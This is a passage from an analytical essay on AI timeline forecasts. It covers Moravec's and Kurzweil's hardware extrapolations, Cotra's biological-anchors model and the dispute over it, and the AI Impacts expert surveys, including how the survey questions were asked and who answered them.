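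The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that tissue used for memory or planning does about as much computing as the same amount of retina. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his history of his forecasts. But if the price of computation halves every two years, a tenfold larger requirement delays the date by less than seven years.

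In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Ray Kurzweil multiplied about 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second each, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He described a specialised neural computer that was 150 million times slower. Closing that gap takes about 27 doublings, or 27 years if computers double in speed every year and 54 if they double every two years.

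Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology grows exponentially and that its doubling time shrinks. As evidence, he reported in *Merging of Mind and Machine*, a Scientific American article, that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

The mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, *SingularityisNear Appendix*, starts from two assumptions. The power of computers at a given cost is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. That knowledge accumulates, and more powerful computers add to it faster. The growth of W is therefore proportional to W itself:

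dW/dt = k × W

A quantity that follows this equation grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil added that the resources going into computing also grow exponentially. Computing power then follows a double exponential, which is steeper than an ordinary exponential but still finite in every year. The derivation also assumes that new knowledge stays as easy to find as the old. If it gets harder to find, k falls and the doublings slow down.

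In a talk that Edge published as *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy as much computing power as the brain has. He allowed more time for the software, which he expected engineers to develop largely by studying the brain, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his description of an AI that will "do everything that any human being can do".

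He got to 2045 by continuing the curve. In the 2005 book, he used a lower figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, so that ten billion brains would do 10²⁶. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would provide

(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

which is a billion times the total for humanity. Kurzweil judged that an expansion on this scale would deserve the name "singularity". With yearly doublings, a threshold of a million would have given a date about ten years earlier, and a threshold of a trillion one about ten years later.

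A bigger problem for both men's forecasts is that fast hardware is not enough without the right software. In 2013, the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 performed more than 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, more than either man's estimate for the brain, and nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Kurzweil conceded that whether the software would exist was "more controversial" than whether the hardware would. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected computers running 100 trillion instructions per second, his estimate for the brain, to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after he expected cheap machines to have that power. Estimates of the brain's computing power based on the retina or synapses give no basis for predicting how long the software will take.

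### Cotra's biological anchors

Machine learning offers a way to estimate how much computation it would take to find the missing program. Engineers build a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and a training process adjusts these values until the network performs well. Finding the program then depends on paying for enough training. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation this training would take for transformative AI. She measured it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. OpenAI had used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time.

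Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew, so she used six quantities from biology as anchors for a guess. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

| Anchor | What it measures | Approximate FLOP | Weight |
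|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing one brain does by about age 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ to 10³⁴ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
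| Evolution | The computing all animals' nervous systems did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | Higher still | 10% |

The lifetime figure is the simplest. Carlsmith had estimated for the foundation that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match a brain. Over 32 years, or about a billion (10⁹) seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because it was only about ten times what GPT-3 had used, and because evolution had given the infant brain advantages in learning that an untrained network lacks.

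For the evolution anchor, she imagined that researchers might have to repeat the whole search that produced human brains. All the animals alive at a typical moment together perform perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that adds up to more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. She supposed that a transformative network would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, ten times the figure for the brain, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. Larger networks need more training examples, and trends at the time suggested nearly 10¹⁵ examples for a network of this size. If each example lasts one second, training takes roughly 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ FLOP. If the network has to work for nearly three hours (10⁴ seconds) before it gets feedback on its performance, each example takes 10,000 times as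 much computation and the total is 10³⁵ FLOP.

The affordable amount of training depends on three trends:

- **Hardware price:** a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the price would halve every two and a half years.
- **Algorithms:** better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which is an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year.
- **Spending:** the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached about 1% of US output. After that it would grow with the economy.

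Multiplying the three gives effective computation, which is the amount of computation a developer can afford when each gain in efficiency is counted as extra hardware. The table below shows this calculation in round numbers, with US output growing by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
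| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 50-fold | 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 700-fold | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2047 | $470 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1,200-fold | 10³⁵ |

A network that needs feedback after three hours therefore becomes affordable in 2047. The same trends reach the one-second version in 2035.

In the full model, each anchor is a wide range of possible computing requirements. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of those ranges, weighted by anchor, that developers could afford by then. Cotra also assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve more slowly as they approached their limits. With that slowdown, by a rough calculation, developers could afford about 10³⁸ FLOP by 2070. That covers the lifetime, short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome anchors, whose weights add up to 65%, and the lower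 end of the long-horizon anchor. This is consistent with the probability of more than 65% by 2070 that Carlsmith took from her model.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the model had given about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. She had warned at the start, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux" and said she had concentrated on the structure of the model.

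### The dispute over biological comparisons

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021, in a long dialogue that Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He argued that a brain and a computer use computation in such different ways that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Similarly, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive in the year computers first used 20 watts.

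He also argued that the computation required depends on what researchers know. They might need far less than a brain uses if they had perfect understanding, and as much as evolution used if they had none. Researchers' position between these extremes in a given year cannot be worked out from biology. He expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant well before 2050. He compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but many people could build in 1920.

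Karnofsky defended the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, although he sympathised with parts of the criticism. He wrote that most of it targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will build transformative AI and how the computation estimates relate to an overall forecast. The model can be read as a loose upper limit on the arrival date, without assuming that AI will come from brute-force training of 2020-style networks. If such training would become affordable around 2050, better ideas could only bring the date forward.

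Treating the model's date of 2050 as an upper limit answers the charge that the model ignores new ideas, but Cotra and Karnofsky both used the model as a central estimate. If 2050 is closer to a latest plausible date than to an even bet, an overall forecast should be earlier. Yet Cotra said in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall probabilities, and Karnofsky's 2021 synthesis put the 50% point at 2060, later than the model did. The upper limit also holds only if brute force would work, which nobody has shown for the larger anchors.

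Another criticism concerns the averaging. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" mixing of approaches, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay, similarly argues that averaging rough guesses works when each is wrong by a small factor, because the errors tend to cancel, but not when the process that produces the guesses has no connection to the truth. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent.

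Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the extreme anchors cancel out. If the model keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, its central estimate barely changes. This is a fair defence of the median but a weaker one of the probabilities at either end. The model gives so much probability to arrival after 2070 mostly because Cotra assigned a combined 20% to the evolution anchor and "none of these", a judgement that no measurement supports.

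Cotra estimated that machine learning was roughly 300 times (about 2.5 orders of magnitude) less efficient than the brain, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out a weakness that critics had overlooked for years. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but the estimate was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020. At the rate of progress Cotra assumed, the efficiency of algorithms would change by a factor of almost 200 in 20 years.

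Events since 2021 have not clearly settled the argument. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, is still the dominant method, and most of its progress has come from more computation and more efficient training, as Cotra assumed. Since 2024, however, developers have also improved models by letting them compute for longer before answering, which Cotra's model does not count. The 2026 essay calls this exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, while Alexander thinks it is too small to matter in a model that spans twelve powers of ten. Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with one successful argument, that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and that both possibilities pointed to an earlier date.

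### Changing the trends

The model's dates are very sensitive to how fast effective computation grows. To test this, Hadshar kept Cotra's anchors and weights but replaced the assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms with forecasts from the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The probability of transformative AI by 2070 fell to about 35%, and the median date moved to around 2080.

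That growth is slow. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range of requirements is about 10³⁵. Closing that gap of twelve powers of ten between 2020 and 2080 takes average growth of only about 1.6-fold a year, while Cotra's trends start at about 2.4-fold (1.3 from falling prices, 1.4 from rising spending and 1.3 from better algorithms). The superforecasters evidently doubted more than the trends, since their direct forecasts for 2070 were much lower than the 35% that the model produced from their inputs.

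Actual growth did the opposite. Alexander reports that in 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements and projections. The table gives the measured rates and how long it would take to close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude if growth never slowed.

| | Cotra's assumptions | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in raw computation per training run | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
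| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective computation | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by twelve powers of ten | 32 years | 12 years |
| Resulting year, starting from 2020 | 2052 | 2032 |

Other estimates are similar. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates that effective computation grows about 12-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that new methods and better data make models of a given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because the most efficient developers may also have the most hardware, or the least, and either pattern distorts comparisons between models.

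Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She used a slower rate for transformative AI because she thought researchers had been able to work directly on the image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need advances in several separate skills. Matching the 2012 image classifier was an easy task, though, and later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the improvements.

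The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed how thin this part of the report was, but mentioned it mainly to support a different complaint, that the model did little more than assume hardware would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He objected that she used single values for uncertain trends, which made the model overconfident. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

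Alexander blames the model's error mostly on its estimate of algorithmic progress, and thinks that correcting this alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. The growth rates in the table suggest a more even split. Correcting only the algorithmic trend closes the gap after 16 years, in 2036, while correcting only the growth of raw computation closes it after 18, in 2038. Developers have made training runs longer as well as more expensive. Cotra left out the increase in length, so her model would have been far off even with a perfect estimate of algorithmic progress.

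Later models kept her way of estimating the requirement and added a feedback loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE as letting AI take over a growing share of the research that improves AI and hardware. In Davidson's model, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the same model, it gave 2030.

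The measured pace cannot continue for long. If a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, spending must grow almost threefold a year for raw computation to grow 3.6-fold. A training run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would then cost more than the world's present annual output before 2040. A date of 2030 or 2032 therefore depends on developers covering most of the distance before they run short of money, chips or electricity. If they fall just short, the rest could take decades at Cotra's slower rates.

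### Cotra's later forecasts

In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to about 35%. One reason was that she had come to think a less capable AI might be enough. If it automated most AI research, it could help to develop whatever else was missing.

She has since stopped using a single event as her milestone. In January 2026, she proposed a more demanding milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It would be reached when a population of AI systems, with robots, power plants and chip factories, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought this was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

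In *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026), Cotra separated several stages that forecasters often merge. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress there without people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow the field down more than losing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in producing AI, including the chips and the power. She warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

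These dates are based mainly on what existing systems can do and little on biology, and here too progress has been faster than she expected. In January, she guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, a model released in February had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her guess was much too conservative. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year.

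Cotra (2026) gave her most recent assessment on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, the AI-testing organisation where she now works. She concluded that AI had probably already made the company's progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If this acceleration compounds, she wrote, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She presents this as the result of extending a trend, not as her median estimate.

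### The probability by 2070

Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates without probabilities, so only the training-cost version gives a probability for 2070. It gives more than 65% with Cotra's original trends and about 35% with the superforecasters' slower trends.

No published figure for 2070 uses the measured trends, but the model allows a rough estimate. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030, it reaches about 10³³ FLOP. If spending then stops rising and only hardware keeps improving, at Cotra's rate, effective computation reaches about 10³⁸ FLOP by 2070, and the probability of transformative AI by then is about 70%. If algorithms also keep improving at her rate, effective computation passes every anchor by the mid-2060s and the probability approaches 90%, the model's maximum. The lifetime anchor now looks wrong, because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times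 as much computation as that anchor requires and was not transformative, but dropping the anchor hardly changes these estimates.

Cotra's method gives a probability of roughly 70% to 90% for transformative AI by 2070 on the trends measured so far. Faster growth has brought the median forward by about 20 years but changed the 2070 figure much less, because her original trends already covered most of the anchors by then. The remaining uncertainty depends mainly on the weights she gave to the largest requirements, and neither biology nor the growth of data centres can show whether those weights are right.

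## Surveys of AI researchers

Cotra had to choose the largest weights in her model by judgement. Surveys of AI researchers collect judgements from hundreds or thousands of people who work on the technology. Karnofsky relied partly on one of these surveys for his 2021 figures. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and results are available for the first three.

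### From individual answers to one curve

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That October it emailed about 20,000 of them, offering each a $50 reward, and received 2,778 responses. To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, it assigned most questions to random subsets of people, so only some were asked when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

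The software also gave each person one of two forms of the question, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains:

- **Fixed probabilities:** in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
- **Fixed years:** how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?

Either form produces three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Suppose that a researcher gets the fixed-probabilities form and answers 5, 20 and 50 years. These were the median answers, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the data. AI Impacts would process them as follows:

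1. Counting from 2023, the answers become 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073.
2. A computer fits a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. The computer looks for the values that make the squared gaps between the curve and the answers add up to as little as possible. Here the best curve has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 16 years, and it gives 9.5%, 50.5% and 89.5% at the three dates.
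3. The curve supplies a probability for every other year too. For 2070 it is about 88%.
4. For each year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from everybody's curves. If only one other person had answered, with a curve that gave 30% by 2070, the combined forecast for that year would be (88% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 59%.

The headline date, 2047, is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. Averaging the dates themselves would be useless because a few people entered enormous numbers. Researchers asked when HLMI would become as likely as not gave a mean answer of 1,310 years. AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years, so the curve of anyone who gave that answer stays at zero for any date of interest and lowers the average.

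A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot always match a researcher's three answers exactly. Adamczewski found one researcher who had given an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

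### The surveys from 2012 to 2023

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply than people can. The groups were the participants in two specialist conferences, the members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050, and the median date for a 90% chance was 2075.

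Grace and her colleagues introduced the stricter definition and the two forms of the question in 2016, when they surveyed authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same conferences in 2019, and 524 of 2,652 took part. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that they changed many of the questions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports their median estimate as a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do almost all the tasks people do now. AI Impacts returned to its own wording in 2022, when 738 people responded, and used it again in 2023.

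| Year asked | Event | 50% chance of the event | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 | Not asked |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | Almost all tasks | 2060 | Not comparable |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2116 |

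Researchers in the 2019 survey gave almost the same date as those in the 2016 survey, even though the 2019 question was about an easier event. This suggests that researchers may pay little attention to exact definitions.

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six, but this does not explain the change, because researchers from the original two venues gave nearly the same dates as the rest. The shift is also far too large to be due to chance differences in who responded.

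Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both included 32 of these tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Researchers expected AI to do most of these tasks within a few years, which left less room for a large shift. Even so, it is odd that they moved the date for AI doing all tasks so much closer while changing their forecasts for individual tasks so little. The year for a 10% chance of HLMI also moved only from 2029 to 2027.

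In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years. Respondents also assessed the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely.

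### The probability by 2070

AI Impacts published its combined forecast as a chart, without a number for 2070. Adamczewski gives three points on the HLMI curve: 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A straight line between the last two gives

50% + 30% × (23 ÷ 63) ≈ 61%

The real curve flattens as it rises, so the true value is a little higher, at about 66% if each doubling of the wait after 2023 adds the same amount of probability. The same two calculations give 30% and 34% for full automation of labour.

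| Event and method | 20% | 50% | 80% | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of all curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 61% to 66% |
| Full automation of labour, mean of all curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 30% to 34% |
| Both questions together, median of all curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 46% to 47% |

Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the published 2116. The last row is his preferred summary. It treats the two questions as two wordings of one question, weights them equally, and uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The median makes the forecast look more certain because extreme answers no longer widen the range of likely dates. He had moderate confidence that the questions should be combined, but very little that the median was better than the mean.

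None of these summaries shows how widely the researchers disagree. The middle half of their estimates ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048. Many of the researchers seem unaware of this disagreement. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

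The 50% point in the 2022 survey was 2060, so the probability for 2070 was probably about 55%. As with Cotra's model, the median date moved earlier, but the probability for 2070 changed much less.

### Why full automation of labour comes 69 years later

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation ought to come no later than HLMI.

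AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Random groups of that size would not differ by 69 years unless the questions themselves caused the gap. AI Impacts says it does not know why they did, but it has suggested several explanations, which have different implications for how much to trust each date.

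The two dates may differ because researchers expect something to interrupt science. They were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question. If that is the reason, both dates are sincere, but the HLMI date leaves out wars, collapses and perhaps bans. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because to bring 64% by 2070 down to 32%, researchers would have to expect about a 50% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation until after 2070.

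The surrounding questions also differed. People in the full-automation group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they would not have considered if asked only about "every task", in which case the later date is the more considered one. It may just as well have fixed their attention on the hardest job they could imagine, which would make the later date too pessimistic.

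The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that people might picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, the HLMI date would describe something closer to AGI without robots. However, researchers do not seem to have seen physical work as the main obstacle to automation. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77).

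Some respondents may also have estimated when employers will replace their workers, although both questions said "feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, likewise describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents read the question that way, the HLMI date is the better guide to what AI will be able to do, and 2116 is a forecast of when employers will adopt it.

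Finally, the gap could come entirely from the questions' wording, even if researchers had the same thing in mind when answering both. They would then have no settled view of when machines will outperform people at everything, and would guess differently depending on the question. Neither date would deserve much trust by itself. This interpretation best supports Adamczewski's decision to combine them.

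The 2116 date is also weak because researchers' forecasts of full automation split into two groups. Adamczewski's charts of the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 show one cluster of researchers near zero and another near certainty, so the average reflects almost no one's opinion. HLMI forecasts also vary widely, but they do not split this way.

Another question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. Most researchers said progress had been speeding up, so 19 years may be too long. But the areas include both methods and goals, and nobody knows how many would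 have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

People who cite the survey mostly leave out the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited it and found that seven gave a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

Forecasts for the same event also differ depending on whether the survey gives researchers a probability and asks for the year, or gives them a year and asks for the probability. In 2023, researchers asked for years gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while those asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

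Answers throughout the survey depended on how the question was asked. Half of the researchers asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 answered 50% or lower. Among those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The same pattern appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts uses both forms of the question because it does not know which is more accurate.

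Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, which produce earlier dates. Their range of 2040 to 2050 is therefore most comparable to the 2040 from the half of the 2023 sample asked the same way, not to the 2047. By this comparison, researchers' expectations were about as early in 2012 as in 2023, although the event in the 2012 survey was easier to achieve.

Wording can matter even more for small probabilities. In a separate study that the survey's organisers cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The far lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that only one study has found an effect of this size, and that people with more mathematical training may be less prone to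 it.

These effects undermine the dates more than the trend. AI Impacts used the same wording and the same two forms in 2022 and 2023, so any bias should be roughly equal in both years and mostly cancel out when the two are compared. Even the half of the 2023 sample with the later forecast, 34 years, expected HLMI sooner than the whole 2022 sample, which had forecast 37 years. The conclusion that researchers' forecasts became much earlier in 2023 is therefore safer than the conclusion that they expected HLMI in 2047.

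### Who answered

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 17% in 2022. Critics have called this response rate too low. AI Impacts replies that it is normal for a survey of this kind, since an analysis of 199 surveys suggests a rate of around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. A larger survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who did not answer think differently from those who did. If the 85% who did not answer would have given HLMI an average chance of 40% by 2070, the true figure for the profession would be about 44%, well below the survey's 61% to 66%.

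AI Impacts compared public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to respond, as were those in Asia. Of these characteristics, only region had a clear connection with the date people gave for HLMI. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

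These checks cannot detect a difference of opinion between two people with similar careers. The more common suspicion is that researchers who worry about advanced AI were more willing to answer. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so they had little information on which to base that choice. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few people quit because they objected to the questions. AI Impacts accepts that specialists in AI safety probably responded more often than others but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

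This is a good reply to the charge of selection bias. But if more than nine in ten respondents had never thought a great deal about the question, most of the dates are quick guesses by busy people who had dozens of other things to consider in 15 minutes.

Groups recruited differently can give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters, most of whom claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

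Open Philanthropy helped fund the 2023 survey. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please funders because such money is easy to raise, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The organisers set most of the questions in 2016, and they publish the anonymised answers, which allowed Adamczewski to challenge their methods.

### Researchers as forecasters

The survey organisers acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the economics and politics that affect the timing of AI progress. Subject experts in other fields have often predicted badly. More experience also does not seem to lead to a particular answer, since neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the dates respondents gave for HLMI.

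The organisers defend the survey by pointing out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. But averaging does not remove errors that people share, and researchers do share some, since one of the two forms of the question pushes a whole group towards later dates. Enthusiasm or gloom about the latest models could also push everyone in the same direction, and a larger sample would not correct this.

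AI Impacts also argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about how that technology will develop, and AI Impacts considers thousands of informed guesses better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. But it calls the survey answers rough estimates and advises people to respond with more careful study instead of acting on the exact numbers.

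In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated progress.

### Surveys since 2023

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2023 survey results in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered. Readers who go by the publication date could easily mistake the 2047 estimate for a recent one. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the result of the latest large survey of experts.

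AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the list of posts on its blog does not include them. Even those answers would now be two years old.

Researchers' attitudes may have changed a good deal since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to compare directly, and a preference for slower development is not a forecast. The published forecasts for HLMI and full automation still date from October 2023, before any of the 2026 models existed.

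## Forecasts from panels, prediction platforms, company leaders and markets

AI Impacts paid its respondents $50 regardless of their answers, so they gained nothing from being accurate. By contrast, forecasting tournaments award prizes for accuracy, prediction platforms rank their users by it, and investors lose money when they misjudge the future. Heads of AI companies also give dates, but their companies can profit from an exciting forecast long before anyone knows whether it was correct. Rewards for accuracy work poorly for forecasts about 2070, because nobody can check those forecasts for more than forty years.

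### The persuasion tournament of 2022

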